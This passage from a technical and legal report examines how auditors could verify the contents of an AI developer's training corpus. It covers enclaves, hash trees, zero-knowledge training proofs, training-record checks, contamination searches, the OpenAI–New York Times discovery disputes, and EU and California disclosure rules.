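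| Enclave with a fixed search program | The agreed scores | The pattern of disk reads, unless the program reads everything | The chip's manufacturer and the agreed code | A list of 67 million entries |
| The three-party pilot | The test result and the model's design | The test code | NVIDIA, Microsoft and the agreed code | GPT-2 and five rows of questions |
| Agentic Witnessing | Up to 40 one-word answers | The questions and a full record | The enclave and the model's judgment | 21 sets of code, up to 25.5 megabytes each, in an emulated enclave |
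| Auditor-in-a-box | The output in the signed plan, as little as one bit | The plan, and any output it assigns to the developer | The enclave and the model's judgment | Example plans in a real enclave |

For the auditor's 500 questions, an enclave that reads the whole corpus in a fixed order looks like the best choice. It hides the questions even from a developer that watches the disk, and the program can ignore capitals and punctuation when it compares text. Private set intersection is better if either side distrusts the hardware and the developer is willing to prepare a list of 10 trillion strings. For hazardous content, the developer could run a term list or classifier over the corpus in the ordinary way, then have a model in the enclave read only the flagged documents. This would reduce billions of documents to few enough for current models to read. The components for all these searches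 exist, and a developer could start with its instruction data, which is small enough to search in an afternoon.

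## Proving that the corpus searched is the corpus used in training

An enclave can show which program searched a corpus, but the program searches whatever corpus the developer loads. Suppose the example corpus includes a 10-billion-token instruction dataset that contains all 100 of the auditor's leaked questions. If the developer leaves that dataset out, the program reads 99.93% of the training data and the attestation is still valid, but all 500 questions score zero. This could happen by accident, for example if a different team keeps the instruction data on a different system.

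A score of zero is good evidence about the model only if all of the following are true:

- The program computed the answer correctly.
- The program searched the data that the developer had declared.
- The developer trained the model on that data and nothing else.

Attestation can verify the computation, and a developer can easily use a cryptographic commitment to make later changes to its declared data detectable. Showing that the developer used no other data is much harder, because the evidence has to account for undeclared data.

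### Fixing the corpus with a hash tree

A commitment is a short fingerprint of data. Once a developer publishes it, anyone can tell if the data later changes. For a large corpus, the usual choice is a hash tree (or Merkle tree), which starts with a hash of each document and combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains.

Suppose a corpus has four documents whose hashes are 17, 35, 62 and 80. To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 101.

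| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Documents | A: 17, B: 35, C: 62, D: 80 |
| Pairs | A and B: 94, C and D: 39 |
| Root | 50 |

The developer publishes the root, 50. If the developer later edits document C so that its hash becomes 63, the combined hash of C and D becomes 42 and the root becomes 71, which no longer matches the published root.

The developer can also prove that C is in the corpus without showing the other documents. It gives the auditor C itself, the hash of D (80) and the hash of A and B (94). She hashes C to get 62, combines 62 with 80 to get 39, and combines 94 with 39 to get 50, which is the published root.

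Real hashes are far longer, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. For 15 billion documents, the path from a document to the root has 34 steps, so a proof is about a kilobyte. The developer should also add a secret random number to each document before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who sees a document's hash could use it to test guesses about the text.

An enclave that reads the whole corpus can recompute the root as it goes and include it in its signed result. The auditor then compares this root with the one the developer published earlier. If the program uses an index instead, the enclave has to build the index itself from the committed documents, because an index supplied by the developer could have entries missing.

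The developer should publish the root before training starts, or at least before it hears about the audit. But an early root doesn't prove that the model was trained on the committed corpus, because the developer could commit to a clean corpus and train on a different one.

### Linking the data to the model with ZkAudit

A zero-knowledge proof can make that connection. It shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use such proofs in a system called ZkAudit:

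1. The developer publishes a commitment to every training example.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order of the examples.
3. The developer trains the model. For each batch of examples, it proves that it calculated the new weights correctly from the old weights and the committed data.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor sends a function to compute on the data, the weights or both. The developer returns the result with a proof that it ran the function on the committed versions.

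To make such a proof, the developer must first express training as equations between whole numbers. For example, to show that a/c rounds to b, the developer proves that 2a + c = 2c × b + r for some r from 0 up to 2c − 1. For 17/5, which rounds to 3, the equation is 39 = 30 + 9. The proof shows that the developer knows numbers that satisfy all the equations, without revealing those numbers.

If the proofs start from random weights and cover every update, they show that no other data affected the final weights. But ZkAudit also lets the developer start from a public pretrained model, and the proofs then don't cover the data used to train that model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured costs by fine-tuning small image classifiers on pictures of flowers, cars and skin diseases, and by training a small film recommender. The image classifiers' accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that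 of classifiers trained the ordinary way.

| Audit | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Does the system rank a film lower than it should? | $0.42 for a rough estimate, $10.59 for a closer one |
| Copyright | Do any of 1,020 flower pictures resemble the copyright holder's picture? | $108 |
| Demographic disparity | How do the training examples divide between groups? | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How would the recommendations change if the inputs were different? | $8,456 |

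The lower prices leave out the proof of training, without which the auditor learns little about the model. The counterfactual audit requires training the recommender twice, so one proof of training must cost about $4,200. The copyright audit costs about ten cents a picture. At that price, checking 15 billion documents would cost $1.5 billion, although comparing strings should be much cheaper than comparing pictures. ZkAudit also gives the developer the auditor's function, so it would hide the corpus from the auditor but reveal her 500 questions to the developer.

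Proving one training step on a single picture took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Even at the faster speed, one machine would need about 23 million years to prove 15 trillion such steps, and a leading language model does far more arithmetic for each token than these models do for a picture.

Newer proofs work for larger models, mostly because they cover less of the training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only the training of an adapter, a small add-on to a model whose weights stay fixed. Each step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove, and a laptop can check the proof of a whole run in under a fifth of a second. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews a similar system for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving each step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio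 held for pretraining, a three-month run would take 250 years to prove on the same hardware.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls proving the full training of a large language model "prohibitively expensive". In its system, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model takes 131 seconds. The developer cannot swap in a different model after seeing the test, but the proof does not cover the training corpus.

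Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic, as their title, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, suggests. But they also write that no technical method of verifying training exists yet.

### Checking the developer's training records

A less demanding approach is for the developer to keep records that are hard to fake and for a verifier to check parts of them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) call this "proof of training data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer records the data in the order it was read, the code and settings, and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Their main experiment trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens of text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

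The verifier makes three checks:

1. Recompute the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer has to derive it from hashes of all the documents. Changing one letter of one document would give different starting weights and a different order, so the developer can't edit the dataset afterwards and still have matching records.
2. Test for recent memory. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. The verifier takes 1% of the documents from each segment between two checkpoints and measures whether the model's predictions for them improved more than its predictions for text it hadn't trained on.
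3. Retrain the model on any suspicious segments and compare the weights with the developer's next checkpoint. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because chips round numbers differently.

The first two checks add about 1.3% to the computing used for training. Retraining costs extra.

| What the developer did | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|
| Joined the records of two training runs | A jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
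| Made up checkpoints between two real ones | No sign of recent memory |
| Declared data it hadn't used | Weaker signs of memory, even when only 5% of a segment is missing |
| Used data it hadn't declared | Nothing in the memory test, but an unusually large change in the weights and a mismatch after retraining |

The auditor with 500 questions is mainly worried about undeclared data. Choi and colleagues detected undeclared data when they added 50% more text of the same kind to a segment, or 5% more of a different kind. A segment held about 490 million tokens, so 5% is about 25 million. All 500 questions come to perhaps 15,000 tokens, about 1/1,600 of that. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance.

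The verifier also has to see the developer's data and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests instead repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust, which could report only whether the results match. Somebody still has to read the training code, because repeating a program can give a perfect match even if the program never trained the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a program could appear to train while only copying in finished weights hidden in the "data".

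Two projects from 2026 make smaller additions to the training data easier to detect. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that anyone can repeat any pretraining step and get exactly the same result. Ordinary training doesn't allow this because computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. OPEN-1B uses the same order on every type of chip, so even one extra document in a step should produce a mismatch. The method makes training about five times as expensive.

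An auditor will still miss added data unless she repeats the step that used it. OPEN-1B's training took about 86,000 steps, judging by the speed and length of the run, so checking 860 at random would give her a 1% chance of catching an addition to a single step. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps, which is possible because they published the corpus. A closed developer would have to do the checks in a secure data centre.

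In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a program keeps records while the model trains. For each update to the weights, it stores a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after. It signs these records in a chain so that nobody can remove one unnoticed. It also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. This slowed training by at most 19% for models of up to 2 billion parameters. The program caught nearly all tampering on the scale earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

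If undeclared data can only be noticed by repeating training updates, the chance of catching it depends on how many updates contain it. When 1% of updates are repeated, the chance is 1% if one update contains undeclared data, 63% if 100 do and 95% if 300 do. A developer trying to raise its test scores would probably need to show the model the test questions many times, which would make them easier to catch.

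The recording program runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't copy or alter what it does. That assumption seems optimistic when the developer has skilled engineers and a strong reason to try. Running the program in an enclave would be safer, but they haven't tested that on a large training run.

### A cheap consistency check

An auditor can also look for missing data by comparing the model with the index. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage that the index says never occurs, part of the training data may be missing from the search. None of the work on training records tests this as an audit method, so the following procedure is only a suggestion:

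1. Collect documents that the developer might have used, such as forum posts, textbook chapters and public instruction data.
2. Give the model the beginning of each document, turn off any web search, and have it continue the text.
3. Keep any continuation that matches the original for at least 50 tokens and that nobody could easily predict.
4. Look up those passages in the developer's index, and ask the developer to explain any that are missing.

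The passage has to be hard to predict. If a model that wasn't trained on it had a 50% chance of predicting each token correctly, it would get 50 in a row right about once in a quadrillion attempts. With a software licence, where the chance might be 95% per token, it would succeed 8% of the time.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that a model can complete a passage even if that exact text is missing from its training data, so a missing passage does not prove that the corpus searched differs from the one used in training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats one of that paper's experiments with a model of a billion parameters. The researchers removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorised sequences from the training data, then tested whether a model trained on the remaining data could still complete them. Many of the sequences were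 licences and other boilerplate, which usually exist in many slightly different versions. A model could learn the wording from those versions even if the exact text never appears.

Before accusing a developer of hiding data, an auditor should search for near matches to the passage the model reproduced, including copies with different capitalization or spacing. The model may also have learned the passage from another model's output. If the passage is distinctive and the developer can't produce even a near copy, the index is most likely incomplete.

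Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because models can recite only a small part of what they trained on, and some developers block long quotations. The check might never detect that a set of 500 short questions is missing from the searched corpus.

### What a complete search has to cover

The developer also has to decide what counts as training data. An index of web pages would leave out instruction data and other parts.

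| Part of training | What to search | Why a search might miss something |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The documents used in every stage, including long documents and worked tasks added late | The index may cover only the first stage |
| Fine-tuning | Instructions, responses and preference data | Different teams may keep these in separate systems |
| Synthetic data | The generated text, and the prompts and documents used to generate it | A model may have reworded a test question |
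| Reinforcement learning | The tasks, reference answers, scoring programs and recorded attempts | The model writes much of the text during training |
| Teacher models | The teacher's outputs and, if possible, its own training corpus | The teacher may pass on an answer without the original question |
| Starting weights | The corpus of any earlier model that the developer built on | The new model's records begin after that training |

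Teacher models are the hardest case. Suppose another company's model memorised the DNA ligase question and then wrote 1,000 biology flashcards to train the new model. One card might explain what DNA ligase does without repeating the question's wording. A search of the new model's corpus would find no copy of the question, and the developer can't search the other company's corpus. The developer can at least tell the auditor which teacher model it used and what it asked that model to write.

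### Ruling out undeclared training

A developer could search all the data on this list and still have trained the model on other data. One way to rule that out is to account for all the work its computers did. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), verifying all or nearly all of the significant work in a data centre could support the claim that no significant unverified work took place there. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the network traffic between the machines and repeating a random sample of the work.

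These proposals are meant for agreements about large training runs, but contaminating a test takes far less computing. Training a model with 100 billion parameters once on 15,000 tokens takes about 9 × 10^15 operations. One modern AI chip can do that in less than a minute, so monitoring designed to detect "significant" work would miss it.

For contamination, accounting for the weights makes more sense. If the developer records every update, the weights after each update must match the weights before the next, from the random starting point to the model that customers use. Even a minute of undeclared fine-tuning would leave a gap in the record. The developer would also have to show that the model it serves uses the final recorded weights. No developer of a closed model is known to offer such a record.

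### Working inside the developer

Cryptography can prove things about data that the developer has committed to, but it can't discover a dataset that the developer never mentioned. A person with access to the developer's systems and staff can look for one. Some companies have pledged to admit evaluators of this kind, who could check a corpus as follows:

1. Find the settings for the training runs that produced the released model, and list every dataset they load.
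2. Compare the number of tokens in the training logs with the number in the index.
3. Pick batches at random from the logs of each stage and look up their text in the index.
4. Ask the engineers which datasets they bought, generated, renamed or removed, and check the answers against purchase and storage records.

Random checks alone aren't enough. The missing instruction dataset in the earlier example is 0.07% of the tokens, so 300 random passages of equal length would have only about an 18% chance of including any of it. Comparing the list of datasets with the index would reveal the omission immediately, if the list is accurate.

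A developer can also mislead an auditor inside the company, by showing her the records of a different training run or keeping her away from the people who know about a dataset. But it would then have to keep its settings, logs, invoices and staff's answers consistent with the false account, which is much harder than leaving a folder out of a search.

An auditor doesn't have to be present for every query. She could check that the corpus is complete, watch the developer compute its Merkle root, and sign the root along with a list of the training stages it covers. Other auditors could then send confidential queries to an enclave that checks the corpus against that root. She would have to return whenever the developer trained the model further, because the signed root wouldn't cover the new data.

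## Who can make a developer answer, and what developers disclose now

An outsider needs the developer's agreement to index its corpus, query it or compare it with the training logs. If the developer refuses, somebody has to compel it. The best-documented attempt so far is a group of copyright cases. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. Other publishers sued in the following months, and in 2025 a judicial panel combined many of these cases with suits by authors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026).

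### How the publishers searched OpenAI's corpus

In February 2024 the Times asked OpenAI for documents showing how much Times content was in the training data. OpenAI offered to let the publishers themselves inspect the pretraining data for ChatGPT's models, but the Times had also asked about fine-tuning. An auditor with the same access couldn't search the instruction data, where test questions are especially likely to appear.

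According to the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in court, OpenAI said at a hearing in September 2024 that it had no tools for searching the datasets efficiently. It proposed a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could search on laptops OpenAI supplied. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was handling the exchange of evidence, called this a "sandbox" and ordered OpenAI to set it up.

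The two sides agreed on the rules on 4 October, and the News Plaintiffs (2024) reported on the first three weeks in a joint letter with OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that it had stored hundreds of terabytes of text for the publishers to search and built a powerful virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) for the purpose. It said it had also installed hundreds of software tools and loaded tens of gigabytes of the publishers' own data. By 1 November the publishers had spent 27 person-days searching and had found millions of their works.

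The publishers complained of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI had shut down searches in progress and refused to install some of their software. OpenAI replied that badly written searches had overloaded the file system, and that the interruptions stopped once the publishers' consultants managed the machine's resources better. It also said the publishers had requested irrelevant software, such as programs for handling maps and sound.

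This arrangement reveals more to each side than a confidential query would. The publishers' lawyers and experts could read OpenAI's training text, and OpenAI received the material they wanted to search for. Sharing that material did little harm to a newspaper whose articles were already published, but under the same arrangement an auditor would have to load her 500 unpublished questions onto a machine that the developer built.

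On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' search data on one of two virtual machines. OpenAI recovered most of it, but without the folder structure and file names, the publishers couldn't use it to show where OpenAI had used their articles. *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*, a press report from that month, quotes letters from both sides. About a week after the loss, the publishers' lawyers wrote that they and their experts had spent over 150 hours searching since the start of the month, and that a week's work would have to be redone. They also said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate.

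OpenAI's lawyers answered that the publishers had requested the change that caused the problem, and that the drive was meant only for temporary storage. OpenAI still maintains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that "No actual data was lost" and that the publishers only had to run their searches again. Having to run them again was the publishers' complaint, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. If the developer had an index, an auditor with a fixed list of questions would lose much less work, because she could repeat all 7,500 lookups in an afternoon.

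### The dispute over who should search

The publishers asked the court to make OpenAI identify and admit which of their works it had used to train each family of models from GPT-1 to GPT-4o. They had already sent OpenAI formal requests about nearly 20 million works, which OpenAI counted as almost 500 million separate requests. OpenAI replied that it couldn't easily identify the articles and that the court's rules allowed it to offer the data as it normally kept it. It also said that it had volunteered to run some of the publishers' more clearly defined searches, but that they hadn't supplied the information it needed.

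After the November loss, the two sides spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI handed over its own searches of the training data nine months after telling the court it couldn't run them.

In July 2026 they asked the court to penalise OpenAI for this and for deleting chat records. They say that OpenAI already had tools for finding their articles in its training data, and that it had built these tools for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to stop its models from repeating copyrighted text. OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August the company's lawyers denied that it had misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

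The public can't tell who is right, because most of the testimony about these tools is blacked out in the published motion. OpenAI had argued earlier that the Giraffe tool didn't do what the publishers were asking for. That may be true, because a program that finds passages a model might repeat isn't necessarily able to look up 20 million articles. The request was still pending on 4 September, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026).

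An index would have made much of this argument unnecessary, because either side could have searched the data quickly. But an index can't recover deleted data. Law360 reported that in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to show their messages about training datasets the company had deleted to the authors suing it. An auditor should therefore ask which datasets no longer exist, as well as which ones the developer has indexed.

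### A court's choice between searching and handing over data

The same court has also considered whether searching data could replace releasing it, though the data was a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, not a training corpus. The publishers wanted the conversations to see how often ChatGPT repeated their articles. OpenAI (2025) proposed to find potentially relevant conversations by matching strings of words and to make only those available.

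Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He found that she had adequately considered users' privacy when weighing it against the relevance of the conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample with personal details removed. OpenAI's first version contained more than 19 billion redactions, nearly 1,000 per conversation, and Wang called it unusable. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million records, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

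Courts might still accept confidential queries on a corpus. OpenAI wanted to run the search itself, and litigants have good reason to distrust a search run by the other side. If the publishers had written the program and an enclave had attested to running it on all the conversations, the privacy argument for searching would have been stronger. The publishers would still have missed anything their program wasn't designed to find, such as a close paraphrase of an article.

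### What the searches found, and what they cost

By September 2026 the publishers had identified more than 10.8 million works as part of their claim. According to PPC Land's summary of OpenAI's brief, the publishers' experts say OpenAI used 6.3 million of these in training, and OpenAI argues there is no evidence for the other 4.5 million. The figures come from OpenAI's account of what the publishers' experts said, but they show that outsiders can search a leading developer's pretraining data for millions of documents.

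The publishers have asked Stein to rule on some of these works without a trial, using a strict test for what counts as a copy. For the Times and the Daily News group, 80% of an article's three-word sequences must occur in OpenAI's copy, and the two texts must share an unbroken run of 16 words. The publishers leave works that fail the test to a jury.

This rule is less sensitive to small edits than the 50-character rule that Xu and colleagues applied to test questions. If "new" becomes "fresh" in the DNA ligase question, 19 of its 22 three-word sequences (86%) stay the same, as do its last 16 words. The edited question would therefore count as a copy, whereas the 50-character rule gave it 47% and labelled it only suspicious. If "when" also became "as", the question would fail both tests.

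The time and money a search like this takes depend mainly on whether the data has already been prepared for searching. OpenAI described the corpus as several hundred terabytes of unstructured text. If that means 300 TB, reading it from one disk at the speed assumed earlier would take about three days. An infini-gram mini index would take up about 132 TB, and storing it would cost roughly $11,000 a month at the price per terabyte estimated earlier. Building the index would take one machine about a year, or 100 machines about four days.

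The legal costs were far higher. The Los Angeles Times reports that the New York Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies. OpenAI says it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on providing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Much of that money went on chat records and other disputes, so neither figure is the cost of searching a corpus. Still, given costs this large, a developer that expects lawsuits might save money by building an index.

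By November 2024, OpenAI had let at least five groups of plaintiffs, including the Authors Guild, inspect its training data. There is less public information about other developers. OpenAI says Anthropic was willing to produce five million user conversations in a separate lawsuit, but those are records of a model's output rather than its training data.

Court inspection is of little use to an auditor who isn't suing anyone. The publishers got access because the contents of the corpus were relevant to their claims. A researcher who suspects a model has memorised her biology test has no comparable claim, and neither does a customer who wonders whether the corpus contains weapons instructions.

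### What regulators can ask for

Regulators can make a developer answer without suing first. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that offer generative AI to people in the state.

| Rule | What the developer has to provide | Who receives it |
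|---|---|---|
| AI Act, public summary | The main sources of training content, including large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites | Everyone |
| AI Act, technical documentation | Where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and how much there was | The Commission, on request |
| AI Act, requests for information | That documentation, and anything else the Commission needs to check compliance | The Commission |
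| AI Act, evaluations | Access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code | The Commission or experts it appoints |
| AB 2013 | A high-level summary of the datasets, including their sources, approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material | Everyone |

Neither law explicitly requires a developer to search its corpus. The public summaries list sources, not individual documents, and AB 2013 gives outsiders no way to check that a summary is accurate.

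The Commission's power to request information comes closest to making a developer answer. Its wording seems broad enough for the Commission to ask a developer to run a particular search and report the result, if the answer matters for one of the Act's duties. For example, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and hazardous content in the corpus is relevant to both. The Commission can fine a developer for a misleading answer, among other grounds, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer might still argue that the Act entitles the Commission only to existing information, not to new searches.

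Contamination is harder to address under the Act, which doesn't require developers to show that their benchmark scores are valid. The Commission could argue that it can't rely on a developer's safety tests if the model was trained on the answers to them. An independent auditor can't make any of these demands herself. She would have to persuade the Commission to make them or to appoint her as an expert.

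### What developers disclose voluntarily

Unless a court or regulator compels disclosure, outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to publish. These disclosures range from the Apertus team's detailed contamination check to the Beam report's description of its "harmful content" filter, which omits how often the filter misses such content.

For a closed model, a useful contamination statement would give the training stages searched, the rule for counting a match, the share of each benchmark that matched, and the model's score without the matching questions. The developer could publish all this without releasing any training text. A filtering statement should give precision and recall on real documents instead of synthetic ones.

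Lawsuits have revealed some details that company publications often omit. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) confirms that it pretrained its models on a filtered version of Common Crawl and on new datasets built from many other websites, and that both included news articles. The publishers' brief, as summarised by PPC Land, adds that OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles whose licence allowed only non-commercial use.

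Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. An evaluator could check whether an index covers all the training data, but only if her agreement with the company gives her access to the dataset lists, training logs and storage records. If she can only test models and attend safety meetings, she couldn't tell an auditor whether a search that found nothing had covered all the data. The agreement would also have to state whether she may publish an unfavourable finding.

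### Could the answers become evidence?

A developer facing copyright claims has another reason to refuse queries. If an auditor's search finds a publisher's articles in the corpus, the publisher could ask a court to order the result disclosed. Such claims can be very expensive. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion over its use of pirated copies.

The OpenAI cases give this objection some support. The publishers asked the court to make OpenAI hand over, or at least list, the internal evaluations it had done since the litigation began. The court refused, but left the publishers free to ask again. A developer also can't count on lawyers' involvement to keep its findings secret, since Wang rejected OpenAI's claim that its in-house lawyers' messages about the deleted datasets were privileged.

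Building an index could be a problem for a developer even if no auditor ever searches it for a news article, because the developer can then hardly tell a court that searching the corpus would be too slow or expensive. But OpenAI's difficulties in searching its data prolonged an inspection rather than preventing it, and the publishers now cite the delay as a reason to penalise the company.

Search results can also help a developer. OpenAI's expert found only 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' text in the sample of 20 million conversations, and the company uses that figure to argue that its models rarely repeat articles. The publishers say OpenAI's deletions and substitutions distorted the sample, and they want the court to bar OpenAI from using it. A search result verified by an independent auditor would be harder to challenge.

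How damaging a match would be also depends on whether training on copyrighted text is legal. OpenAI argues such training is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It cites two federal rulings from June 2025 that found training to be fair use in other cases. OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked Stein in September 2026 to rule in their favour, and Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) says a trial may follow. A win for OpenAI would make it much less risky for a developer to admit that an article was in the corpus, but it might not protect a developer that got its copies illegally. The Authors Guild (2026) accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of pirating books as well as training on them.

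Until the courts settle this, a developer and an auditor could reduce the risk in three ways.

**Auditors can ask narrow questions.** OpenAI itself proposed a targeted search of its chat records instead of a full release. An auditor's search for 500 biology questions would reveal nothing about a newspaper's articles. If some of the questions come from a textbook, a perfect match could interest its publisher. The auditor could leave those questions out, or accept a total for the whole test instead of a score for each question.

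The developer and the auditor can agree in advance on what a search will output. OpenMined's procedure lets the developer approve both the program and the results, and Rowstron's system gives only one-word answers. A count of documents that explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, doesn't identify who wrote them. This limits what the auditor could be forced to reveal later, because she never receives the text, but it doesn't protect any records the developer keeps of the search.

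Beers and Toner propose a legal safe harbour that would protect auditors from account suspensions and legal reprisals, but the developer could still be sued over an auditor's findings. They also suggest legislation to make developers cooperate with important research that they would prefer to decline. They model this on a proposed American law that would require social media companies to open internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

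Such a law could also keep the answers to safety queries out of copyright cases. The United States already does something similar for transport accidents, where nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence in a suit for damages. Beers and Toner don't propose this, and publishers would probably object that it hides proof of copying. But the protection could be limited to the auditor's results, so publishers could still sue and have the corpus searched for their own work, as the Times did.
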